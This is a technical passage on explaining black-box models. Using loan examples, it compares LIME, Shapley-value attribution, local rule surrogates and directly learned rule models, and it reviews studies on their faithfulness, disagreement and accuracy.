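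$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the change in the average output when feature $i$ is added to the set $S$. The fraction weights each change so that the sum is an average over all possible orders of adding the features.

Ella's rule has two features, so there are only two orders. We use the lender's other new borrowers as the background and assume that half of them have a debt of at most 40%, 80% have no missed payment, and these two conditions are independent.

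| Features fixed at Ella's values | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Debt | 0.8 |
| Payment record | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.8-0.4)+(1-0.5)\bigr] = 0.45, \qquad \phi_{\text{record}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.5-0.4)+(1-0.8)\bigr] = 0.15.$$

The scores add up to 0.6, the difference between Ella's output of 1 and the average of 0.4. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and LIME lacked it in the example above. They also require two other properties. Missingness means that an absent feature gets a score of zero. Consistency means that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. They prove that, among methods that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties.

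The scores are unique only for a given background. If 90% of the background had low debt and half had a clean record, Ella's scores would be 0.075 for debt and 0.475 for her record. The rule would be the same, but her debt score would fall from three times her record score to less than a sixth of it.

The background can also hide a feature completely. If the black box were the whole loan model, credit history would determine which rules apply to Ella. But nobody in a background of new borrowers has a long history, so credit history would score zero.

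Lundberg and Lee define $v$ to account for how the features depend on one another, but a common shortcut treats them as independent. The software then combines Ella's values with other people's, which can produce impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history. The black box's outputs for these made-up applicants also count towards Ella's scores.

### What the scores leave out

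Ella can read the debt threshold from rule A1, but not from her scores, which depend on how many people in the background pass each test. The scores would be the same for any other test that she and equally many people pass. Suppose half the new borrowers have a debt between 20% and 60%. A rule that approved people in this range with a clean record would give Ella the same 0.45 and 0.15. Under rule A1, she could pay off her debt and keep the approval, but she couldn't let it rise to 50%. Under the other rule, she could let it rise to 50% but couldn't pay it off.

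The scores also don't show that the rule requires a borrower to pass both tests. Finn, another new borrower, has a debt of 50% and a missed payment, so he fails both. With the original background, each feature gets a score of −0.2. Finn might think that fixing one problem would get him halfway to a loan, but the rule would still refuse him. Chloe, who has the same debt and a clean record, gets −0.45 for debt and +0.05 for her record. Someone who reads the rule can see that Finn has to fix both problems and that Chloe only has to reduce her debt.

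### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Twenty features have about a million subsets, so computing every $v(S)$ soon becomes impractical. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates the scores with a weighted linear regression like LIME's, but with different weights. For $M$ features, a set that keeps $s$ of the case's values gets the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

With four features, this weight is 0.25 for sets of one or three features and 0.125 for sets of two. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the regression to match the average output and the case's own output exactly. LIME gives more weight to variants that keep more of the case. Lundberg and Lee show that its usual settings don't produce Shapley values.

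TreeSHAP, from *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), uses the structure of trees to compute exact Shapley values in polynomial time, even for large ensembles. It also combines the explanations of many cases to describe the whole model. Exact computation removes sampling error, but a user still has to choose a background dataset.

### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explanations of a black box must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation always matched the black box, a lender could make decisions with the explanation alone and would not need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten. Since nobody can tell which applicants those are, Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

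Rudin is more concerned that an explanation may use different features from the black box, like the surrogate that used income in place of postcode. Her example is COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and COMPAS appears to be non-linear. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not use race beyond these correlations. She would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

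Explanations can also contain too little detail. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that a classifier relies on. In Rudin's example, the map for the label "Siberian husky" looks nearly the same as the map for "transverse flute", so the maps can't explain why the classifier chose one label over the other.

The argument that explanations must be wrong applies best to surrogates, which predict labels for other cases and so can disagree with the black box. Ella's Shapley values don't predict anything about other people, and they would be exact however complicated the black box was. But very different rules produce the same scores, which is closer to Rudin's complaint about missing detail.

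### Replies to Rudin

Ribeiro and colleagues had already accepted that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, so they concluded that it should aim to be faithful near one case. This avoids Rudin's dilemma, because a true statement about one decision doesn't make the black box unnecessary. For example, "a debt above 60% always leads to refusal" could be exactly true of an ensemble without describing how it treats anyone else. LIME doesn't guarantee this accuracy, however, and its scores don't show how far from Ella the linear model stops working.

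A narrow answer is often enough to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Anyone who saw these scores would doubt that the classifier would work on other texts, even without knowing any thresholds.

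Another reply is that attribution methods work on any model. A lender can compare a forest and a neural network with the same method, and an auditor can examine a model that someone else built. Rudin wants institutions to replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions, but an auditor usually has no power to replace the model.

Attribution also doesn't change accuracy, because the black box still makes the decisions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, list this as one advantage of post-hoc methods. It matters only if a readable model would be less accurate, which Rudin disputes for tabular data with meaningful features. Wide applicability and unchanged accuracy are reasons to want explanations of black boxes, but they don't make those explanations more faithful.

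### Tests against a known answer

Researchers can measure faithfulness directly by explaining a model they already understand. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and logistic regressions on product reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words. LIME, which listed ten words per review, found over 90% of the words that the models had used. This is a good result, but the test measured only whether LIME found those words, so an explanation could pass it with badly wrong scores.

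In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) tested how well KernelSHAP and LIME rank features. They applied both methods to an explainable boosting machine, a transparent model that adds up a curve for each feature and terms for some pairs of features. The model used health-survey answers to identify people who had had a heart attack. The team then compared each method's ranking with the model's own.

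Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. KernelSHAP rose from 0.724 with 25 samples to 0.870 with 500. If there are no ties, this means it put 86% of feature pairs in the right order with 25 samples and about 93% with 500. LIME stayed near 0.63, or about 81% of pairs, however many samples it used. Its ten highest-ranked features had a Jaccard overlap of 0.45 with the true top ten, where the overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. This means that about six of LIME's ten were correct and four were wrong, though the researchers describe it as getting roughly half wrong.

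These figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define the model's "exact global importances". For a single-feature term, a natural measure is the average absolute contribution, which is nearly the same as SHAP's average. But SHAP splits a two-feature term between its features, whereas the model's own ranking may treat the pair separately. LIME's coefficients instead measure the effect of local changes. Different definitions of importance could therefore explain part of the remaining gap, and more samples wouldn't close that part. The rise from 0.724 to 0.870 can't come from the definitions, because they stayed the same.

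The "samples" are probably survey respondents whose explanations the team averaged, since the study also gives a sample size for TreeSHAP, which doesn't need random variants. If so, some of KernelSHAP's error with 25 samples came from averaging over too few people. The test would then show how well an average of many explanations ranks the features of a whole model, but not how faithful the explanation of any one person's prediction is.

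Bin Tareaf and colleagues also report a tau of 0.884 for TreeSHAP, but they applied TreeSHAP to XGBoost, an ensemble of trees, and compared its feature ranking with that of a different model, the boosting machine. The two models' predictions correlate very closely, but the models may still rely on different features, so TreeSHAP could be perfectly faithful to XGBoost and still score 0.884.

### Decision trees hidden in language models

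In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained language models to follow small decision trees, so that the rule behind each model's decisions was known. They fine-tuned 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten input fields. Each model followed a random tree of depth one to four that used as many fields as it had levels. A second language model received ten of the fine-tuned model's decisions, with or without information about its internals, and wrote a rule. A third applied this rule to 90 new inputs.

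The results below are for the models that were not trained to explain themselves. Gradient attribution measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in how the model represents each field, and relevance patching refines this method. The field score is 100 if the written rule names exactly the fields in the hidden tree.

| Extra information | Accuracy, depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Field score |
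|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% | 61.6 |
| Gradient attribution | 96.6% | 87.7% | 68.5% | 58.6% | 73.6 |
| Relevance patching | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% | 78.4 |

Averaged over all depths, gradient attribution raised accuracy by about three points and relevance patching by about five. Other tools for inspecting a model's internals did no better than the ten decisions alone.

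The attributions were much better at identifying the right fields than at predicting decisions. At depth four, relevance patching raised the field score from 34.0 to 56.7 but accuracy by less than four points. A tree of that depth has 15 tests, and knowing which four fields they use doesn't reveal the thresholds or the order. Ella's scores had the same gap.

Knowing that the hidden rule was a tree helped about as much as seeing inside the model. A program that used only the ten decisions, and took a vote among trees that fitted them, averaged 77.1% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for gradient attribution and 79.7% for relevance patching.

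Explanations that the model itself generates could also help, if they were true. Zhong and colleagues found that explanations from models trained to output their real rule raised accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%, more than any attribution did, while explanations from models trained to output a false rule lowered it from 75.0% to 73.1%.

The hidden rules in these tests were simple and used clearly labelled fields, so attributions may help less with ordinary models. Zhong and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP, so the gains from those methods may differ in size.

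### When methods disagree

For most black boxes nobody knows the correct attributions, so users often compare several methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

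Krishna and colleagues derived six measures of agreement from the interviews. Four measure whether two explanations list the same top features, and whether those features also have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. The interviewees mostly ignored the size of the scores because different methods use different scales.

Krishna and colleagues then applied six explanation methods to several models. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Agreement on the top five features was somewhat higher, but the data has only seven features, so two random lists of five would share 71% of their entries on average. Disagreement was stronger on German credit data, which has 20 features, and it was at least as strong for neural networks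 as for logistic regression.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For Ella, LIME gives debt and payment record equal scores, while SHAP with the original background scores debt three times as high as payment record. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats such methods as local approximations of the same black box that differ in how they vary the inputs and measure error. LIME compares Ella with altered versions of her own data, while SHAP compares her with the background.

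In practice, users don't know which comparison they need. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the black box so that explanations from different methods agree, which lets developers control the amount of disagreement. This loses the advantage of leaving the black box unchanged. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a complete explanation. Every method could give debt the top score, and none would include the 40% threshold.

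### Can metrics settle the matter?

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026). Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records how much the output changes. The table shows the range of average results across groups of models with similar predictive performance, for cases that every model classified correctly.

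| Metric | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (1 is best) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

The faithfulness metric changes features and checks whether the output changes as the attribution scores predict. Feature ablation does far better than the other methods on this metric, but Pereira and colleagues suspect this is because the method and the metric use similar logic. The selectivity metric removes features in order of importance and tracks the output. The three methods score almost the same on it.

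Sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes after small changes to the case. LIME does well on it despite its poor faithfulness, which is possible because an explanation that never changed would be perfectly stable and tell the user nothing. Someone therefore has to decide which property matters before using a metric to rank the methods. LIME's low faithfulness may also reflect its settings. Pereira and colleagues used a narrow width of 0.1 and only 200 variants per case, and they note that LIME is sensitive to the width.

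### What a score can't reveal

People often want to know what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and similar methods are sometimes no better than guessing at predicting this.

The reason is easiest to see with one feature, where the SHAP score is the output minus the average output. Suppose a black box looks only at debt, gives Ella a 70% chance of approval and averages 50% over the background data. Her score is +0.20, whether the chance of approval rises or falls with debt near her level of 30%, as long as the average output stays at 50%.

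The theorem extends this to many features. It covers methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus the average, and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and LIME generally isn't complete. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks are. Then for any behaviour near the case and any score, some model in the class has both. Anyone who uses the score to decide between two behaviours faces the limit

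$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

where sensitivity and specificity are the chances of a correct answer for the least favourable model with each behaviour. Tossing a coin reaches the limit, with 0.5 for both.

This is a worst case, and a real black box may be easier to explain, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. In a simple family of one-feature models, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to guessing on both. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

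Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the black box directly. To find out how much debt Ella can have and still be approved, the lender can rerun her application with debts of 35%, 40%, 45% and so on, and will see the approval turn into a refusal just above 40%. This gives a reliable answer, but only for Ella and the changes the lender tries.

### When an explanation rules something out

Günther and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether a local explanation tells the user anything beyond the prediction. Before Ella gets an explanation, the black box could be any model that belongs to a known class and approves her. Afterwards, it must also produce the explanation she received. They call the explanation informative if, for at least some random samples of other applicants, the remaining models can label the sample in fewer ways than the original set could.

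By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A deep enough tree can isolate each sampled applicant in a tiny region, give that region any label, and then adjust its output elsewhere to produce Ella's SHAP scores. The scores therefore don't rule out any labelling of the sample. The same is true of anchors, which are local rules such as "98% of applicants with low debt and a clean record get the same decision". Explaining a limited number of further cases doesn't help. Both methods become informative if the tree's depth is limited.

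Günther and colleagues take this as support for their conjecture that only decision functions that are already simple allow useful local explanations everywhere. For small models, that seems to favour Rudin, since a lender with a shallow tree could just show the tree. But some models are simple enough for the theorems and still too large to read. A tree of depth ten can have 1,023 tests, and some neural networks are smooth enough for gradient explanations to be informative. For such models, they suggest adding facts about the model's stability to the explanation. They also cite research showing that providers can make explanations misleading, so a user may need to verify these facts independently.

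"Informative" is a low bar as well. An explanation passes if it excludes some labellings, even if it leaves the applicant's own question unanswered.

### Explanations with an error rate

Some newer methods measure how often an explanation fails. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) describe a loan approval explained by the applicant earning at least $65,000 and having a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%. If 2% of the people who meet both conditions are refused, the explanation has a relevance error of 0.02.

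They extend this idea to linear explanations with at most $k$ features and require the contributions to add up to the black box's output for the case. They call such explanations anchored, but these are unrelated to the anchor rules above. In one of their examples, a borrower gets an interest rate of 8%, with a low debt ratio contributing −3 points and a short credit history +11. The relevance error now measures how far the black box's outputs differ from the borrower's among all people whose contributions add up to the same total.

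Minimizing this error is intractable for neural networks, so Koriche and colleagues minimize the average squared difference between the explanation and the black box near the case. They prove that the relevance error is at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times this difference. A larger $\sigma$ makes the comparison cases resemble the original more closely, which is the opposite of what a larger width does in LIME. With five features and $\sigma = 0$, all combinations of features count equally and the factor is 32, so the bound is nearly useless. With $\sigma = 2$, each feature differs from the original in only about 12% of the comparison cases, and the factor is 1.9.

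In their experiments, LIME kept to the limit on features but consistently failed to match the black box's output for the case being explained, as it did for Ella. MAPLE, another local method, used too many features. The anchored explanations had lower relevance errors than LIME's across the settings tested. LIME sometimes matched the neighbouring cases better because it did not have to match the output for the case being explained.

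## Is it better to learn rules from the data or from a black box?

Comparing attributions with rules doesn't show whether it is better to learn from the data or from a black box, because the two differ in form. A more direct test compares rules learned from the true labels with rules learned from the black box's labels. Mahya and Fürnkranz (2023) ran such a test in *An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations* and found that rules learned without access to the black box often matched its predictions at least as well as rules made to explain it.

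Most of the rule sets and trees in this comparison are flat, but the same question applies to two-level models. BETA and MUSE learn to imitate a black box, while a Mixture of Decision Trees usually learns from true labels.

### Training a tree on the black box's labels

The simplest rule surrogate is an ordinary decision tree trained on the labels that the black box assigns. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "oracle coaching", where the oracle is the black box. It works for any black box because the tree learner needs only the black box's outputs.

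A tree that copies a black box on all inputs can also become too deep to read. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) trained such trees to copy forests, neural networks and support vector machines. On the COMPAS data, the trees were 12 levels deep.

### LORE and GLocalX

LORE, the method that Guidotti and colleagues proposed instead, trains a small tree around one case. To explain Chloe's refusal (3-year history, 50% debt, no missed payment), it would work as follows:

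1. Start with many copies of Chloe's record.
2. Swap values between records and replace some values at random, keeping the records with the best scores. Repeat this for ten generations.
3. Run the whole process twice, once to find similar applicants whom the black box also refuses and once to find similar applicants whom it approves.
4. Train a tree on the two groups together, about 1,000 invented applicants in all, using the black box's labels.
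5. Report the path that Chloe follows through the tree, along with the paths to approval that would require the fewest changes.

If $x$ is Chloe's record, $B$ the black box and $d$ a distance between 0 and 1, the score of an invented applicant $z$ in the search for refusals is

$$\mathbf{1}[B(z)=B(x)] + \bigl(1-d(x,z)\bigr) - \mathbf{1}[z=x].$$

An applicant with the same label as Chloe scores at least 1, and more if their records are similar. One with a different label scores less than 1. The last term keeps exact copies of Chloe's record from scoring highest. The search for approvals uses the same formula with the label condition reversed.

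If the black box followed the loan table, LORE could report that Chloe was refused because her history is under 5 years and her debt is above 40%. It could add that she would have been approved with either a debt of at most 40% or a history of at least 5 years. This is more helpful than the default label she gets from the loan table.

Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with a single tree for the whole dataset. On the COMPAS data, LORE's tree gave the explained case the same label as the black box 94.2% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the single tree. On the German credit data, the figures were 92.5% and 88.0%. LORE's trees were less than five levels deep on average. But in 6% to 8% of cases, LORE's tree predicted the opposite of the decision it was supposed to explain.

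A separate rule for every applicant doesn't give an overview of the black box. GLocalX (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) merges local rules into a global set. According to Mahya and Fürnkranz, it starts with the most similar pair of explanations. If the two don't conflict, it joins them into a more general one, which usually lowers fidelity. If they conflict, it makes them more specific. It keeps the merged version only if this is simple and accurate enough. At the end, it drops rules with low fidelity, and a parameter $\alpha$ controls how many it keeps.

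### Selecting rules from an ensemble

A forest of 500 trees of depth two already contains up to 2,000 rules, one for each path. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, choose a handful by solving

$$\max_{z} \; \lambda \sum_{j} \phi_j z_j \; - \; (1-\lambda)\sum_{j} \xi_j z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if the method selects rule $j$ and 0 otherwise. The loss $\xi_j$ counts the training cases that the rule labels wrongly. The stability $\phi_j$ measures how often the rule's tests recur elsewhere in the forest. Every training case must satisfy exactly one selected rule, so the rules never overlap on the training data. New cases may still match several rules or none.

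The loss uses the true labels. The forest therefore supplies the candidate rules, but the method doesn't fit them to the forest's predictions.

Bonasera and Carrizosa compared their method with three older ones that combine weighted or averaged rules. Each method could select at most four rules, and the table gives averages over 14 datasets with two labels.

| | Bonasera and Carrizosa | RuleFit | SIRUS | Node Harvest |
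|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 79% | 80% | 68% |
| Fidelity to the forest | 89.3% | 90.3% | 94.6% | 82.1% |
| Share of the forest's trees that contain a test from the rules | 35.5% | 17.8% | 6.4% | 11.2% |

SIRUS and the new method are equally accurate, but SIRUS matches the forest's labels in five more cases out of a hundred. However, its rules share tests with far fewer of the forest's trees than the new method's rules do. This is probably partly because SIRUS restricts its thresholds to a few fixed points in the data, so they rarely match the forest's exactly. Bonasera and Carrizosa distinguish external fidelity, which concerns a model's outputs, from internal fidelity, which concerns how the model reaches them. Here SIRUS is the better choice for predicting the forest's decisions, and the new method is better for seeing typical pieces of the forest.

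Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, select rules from boosted ensembles that predict numbers. Their method can also shorten a rule, for instance by keeping only the first two of the five tests on a path. It chooses the rules and their weights to minimize squared error against the true outcomes, so the result is a standalone model.

In one test, models predicted how long 21,023 intensive-care patients would stay. A single tree accounted for 21% of the variation in length of stay ($R^2 = 0.21$), an ensemble of 1,000 trees for 32%, and ten rules selected from the ensemble for 31%. Each rule adds or subtracts a number of days, and a doctor adds up the days for all the rules a patient satisfies.

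On 25 other datasets, the selected rules consistently outperformed both small models learned directly from the data and trees trained on the ensemble's predictions. Liu and colleagues suggest that rule sets did better because they are more flexible than small trees. If so, the results support using rule sets and finding good candidate rules in an ensemble, but they don't support training a model to copy the ensemble's predictions.

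### How fidelity limits accuracy

Suppose a black box has accuracy $a$, and a surrogate copies it with fidelity $f$ on the same test cases. They disagree on a share $1-f$ of the cases. If there are only two labels, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Let $g$ be the share of cases where only the surrogate is right, and $h$ the share where only the black box is right. Then

$$g+h = 1-f \qquad \text{and} \qquad s = a+g-h,$$

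where $s$ is the surrogate's accuracy.

The surrogate does worst if it is wrong in every disagreement. Then $g=0$ and $h=1-f$, so $s=a+f-1$. This is possible only if the black box is right often enough that $a+f \ge 1$.

It does best if as many disagreements as possible fall on the black box's mistakes. If $f \ge a$, all of them can, and $s=a+1-f$. If $f<a$, there are more disagreements than mistakes. The surrogate can then correct all the mistakes, but it must be wrong in the remaining $a-f$ of cases, so $s=1-(a-f)$. Together, these cases give

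$$a+f-1 \;\le\; s \;\le\; 1-|a-f|.$$

If a black box has an accuracy of 0.86 and its surrogate has a fidelity of 0.90, the surrogate's accuracy lies between 0.76 and 0.96. A fidelity of 0.99 would narrow this range to 0.85–0.87.

The surrogate may also be as accurate as the black box. If its fidelity is 0.90, it corrects 50 of the black box's mistakes among 1,000 applicants and makes 50 new ones. The lender could then replace the black box with the surrogate without losing accuracy, as Rudin would recommend. But if the lender kept the black box, the surrogate would misdescribe 100 of its decisions.

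By the same argument, two models with accuracies $a$ and $s$ must agree on at least $a+s-1$ of the cases. Two models that are each 90% accurate agree at least 80% of the time, even if neither learned from the other. They usually agree more often, since some cases are hard for both. A rule learner that predicts the true labels well therefore also has fairly high fidelity to any accurate black box.

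### JRip against GLocalX

Mahya and Fürnkranz planned to use six public datasets with two labels each, and they report the rule comparison for four of them. Their black boxes were random forests. They explained each forest with GLocalX, which built on LORE's local rules, and separately trained JRip on the true labels. JRip is a version of RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995. It grows each rule on one part of the data, prunes it on another, and later relearns individual rules, taking the others into account.

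| Dataset | Accuracy, GLocalX | Accuracy, JRip | Fidelity, GLocalX | Fidelity, JRip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 76.2% | 83.9% | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| German (credit risk) | 70.0% | 71.2% | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| NHANES I (mortality) | 78.8% | 82.3% | 81.9% | 83.8% |
| COMPAS (reoffending within two years) | 75.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% | 83.6% |

JRip did better on both measures on every dataset, even though GLocalX used the best value of $\alpha$ for each one. The differences in fidelity are between 1.5 and 4.5 points. The largest is on the German data, where the test set was a fifth of only 1,000 applicants, so the difference amounts to about nine people.

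The two methods also learned from different amounts of data. Mahya and Fürnkranz trained the forest on 60% of each dataset, used the next 20% for GLocalX, and kept the last 20% for testing. They trained JRip on the first 80%. On the German data, JRip therefore learned from 800 applicants, the forest from 600, and GLocalX from explanations of 200. LORE generates many synthetic applicants around each of those 200, so the difference is smaller than these counts suggest. JRip still had more true labels than the forest, which could explain some of its lead in accuracy.

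GLocalX was also a weak baseline. About 76% of the people in the Adult data earn at most $50,000, and 70% of the applicants in the German data are good risks. Always predicting the more common label would be about as accurate as the GLocalX rules on these two datasets. The results therefore show that learning rules directly from the data can beat one surrogate, but a better surrogate might have done as well.

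Using more rules did not consistently raise fidelity. On the Adult data, GLocalX reached a fidelity of 85.6% with 96 rules, 94.2% with 10, and 91.1% with two, while JRip used 28 rules.

JRip's rules were generally longer than GLocalX's. One JRip rule predicts a high income for married people aged 29 to 55 who have a master's degree, work in sales and work at least 38 hours a week. A GLocalX rule predicts a high income for anyone aged 41 to 49 who works at least 57 hours. Another GLocalX rule predicts a high income for anyone aged at least 46 with a capital gain of at most $6,808. This rule is short but hard to make sense of, since a low capital gain is hardly a sign of a high income.

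Mahya and Fürnkranz ran a similar test with methods that produce feature weights. They compared GA2M, an additive model of the same type as the explainable boosting machine, which learned from the data, with MAPLE, a post-hoc method. GA2M had higher accuracy on five of six datasets and higher fidelity on five. The difference in fidelity was largest on the Adult data, at 90.1% against 73.4%.

### A larger benchmark for random forests

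In November 2026, Mairhöfer and colleagues published a much larger comparison. They applied 12 methods to random forests of 500 trees, using 11 simulated problems and 67 public datasets, 39 with labels and 28 with numerical outcomes. As a reference, they trained an ordinary decision tree on the true outcomes. For most of the trees, every leaf had to contain at least 10% of the training cases, which limited each tree to ten leaves.

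Only six of the methods could handle labels. The table shows how five of them performed on the 39 datasets. F1 here measures predictive performance, giving each label equal weight.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| inTrees | Selects rules from the forest's trees by their errors on the true labels | Best average rank for both fidelity and F1 |
| CTree | Trains a tree on the forest's labels, choosing features by statistical tests | Second for fidelity |
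| OC-CART | Trains an ordinary tree on the forest's labels | Third for fidelity, and best on the largest datasets |
| ART | Builds a new tree that resembles the forest's trees | Among the smallest models |
| MRT | Picks the forest's most typical tree | Closest to the forest in which features it used, but large |

inTrees, the method that matched the forests best, doesn't use their predictions as its target. This agrees with what Mahya and Fürnkranz found for JRip, although inTrees takes its candidate rules from the forest. Mairhöfer and colleagues mostly report ranks, which don't show how large a method's lead was.

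Comparing OC-CART with the reference tree best isolates the effect of copying the forest, since the two differ only in the labels they learned from. In a simulation of recognizing digits on a faulty seven-segment display, OC-CART had the higher F1 score in the basic version. When 17 irrelevant features were added, the reference tree had the higher score and also matched the forest more closely than any surrogate did. Copying the forest's labels therefore gave no consistent advantage.

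For numerical outcomes, SLIM, a surrogate tree with a linear model in each leaf, learned from the forest's predictions. It matched those predictions most closely on 23 of the 28 datasets and had the best average rank for predicting the true outcomes. It outperformed the reference tree, which learned from the true outcomes but gives every case in a leaf the same prediction. The benchmark had no version of SLIM trained on the true outcomes, so SLIM's success may be due to its linear models rather than to learning from the forest.

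In the simulations with labels, ART used two to five tests, most of the other methods used five to nine, and MRT used 25 to 76. SLIM used few splits, but this count excludes the coefficients in its leaves, which a reader also has to follow.

Some methods often failed to run. Node Harvest, for example, produced results for only 13 of the 28 numerical datasets. Mairhöfer and colleagues used recommended or default settings throughout, so tuning could change the ranking. They left it to future work to measure stability, which is how much the rules change when the training data changes slightly. A lender that retrains its rules every year would need to know how stable they are, since customers may ask why the reasons for its decisions have changed.

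### When copying a black box helps

Copying a black box can improve a rule model if the true labels are noisy. Suppose 70% of the applicants of a certain kind repay, so the best label for them is "approve". If the training data has only five such applicants, there is about a 16% chance that most of them defaulted, in which case a tree that isolates them will learn to refuse everyone like them. An ensemble may avoid this mistake because it averages many trees, some of which group the five with similar applicants. If the ensemble labels all five "approve", a tree that learns from its labels will do the same.

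A black box can also supply extra labelled cases. The lender could invent 500 more applicants of this kind and label them with the ensemble, which would help a tree learner place its thresholds precisely. LORE uses the same idea when it creates applicants near the boundary between approval and refusal. Labelling invented cases is also useful when the original training data is confidential but the owner lets others query the model.

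However, these labels contain no new information about who repays. If the ensemble is wrong about a group, training the tree on 500 more of its labels will only reinforce the mistake. Copying is most likely to help when the black box is clearly more accurate than a rule model learned from the data and when true labels are scarce. With plenty of reliable labels, there is less noise to smooth out. A lender that wants a readable model can train one on actual repayment outcomes and another on the black box's labels, then compare their accuracy on past borrowers left out of both models' training data.

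### When the black box has to be audited

An auditor, by contrast, wants to know how the lender's ensemble treats applicants, including its mistakes. Mahya and Fürnkranz conclude that interpretable models can replace post-hoc methods, but their own figures suggest this may not hold for audits.

The bound linking fidelity and accuracy makes it possible to check this for the Adult data. The paper's rule comparison doesn't list the forest's accuracy, but if all the figures refer to the same forest and the same test cases, it must have been between about 80% and 82%. That is lower than JRip's 83.9%. The share of cases that both a rule set and the forest get wrong is

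$$\frac{1-a-s+f}{2}.$$

By this formula, JRip's rules repeated about four fifths of the forest's mistakes, while the GLocalX rules repeated at least 94% of them. JRip still had higher overall fidelity because it agreed with the forest more often when the forest was right. An auditor looking for people whom the forest wrongly labels as low or high earners would miss more of them with JRip's rules. GLocalX may have repeated more mistakes partly because it predicts the common label too often, so its rules don't necessarily explain those mistakes.

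An auditor can't tell from either rule set which features the forest used. JRip's sample rules all test marital status, while the GLocalX rules printed beside them test age, working hours and capital gains. Both sets match the forest in about 95% of cases, so the auditor can't use fidelity to determine whether the forest treats married people differently. That would require testing the forest directly, for instance by changing marital status in real records.

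## How much accuracy does transparency cost?

A lender that replaces its ensemble with rules may lose some accuracy that it would keep by explaining the ensemble afterwards. The accuracy lost to transparency is the gap between the best readable model and the best black box on the same cases. In recent tests it ranges from almost nothing in a large health survey to an average of nearly nine percentage points across 30 smaller datasets.

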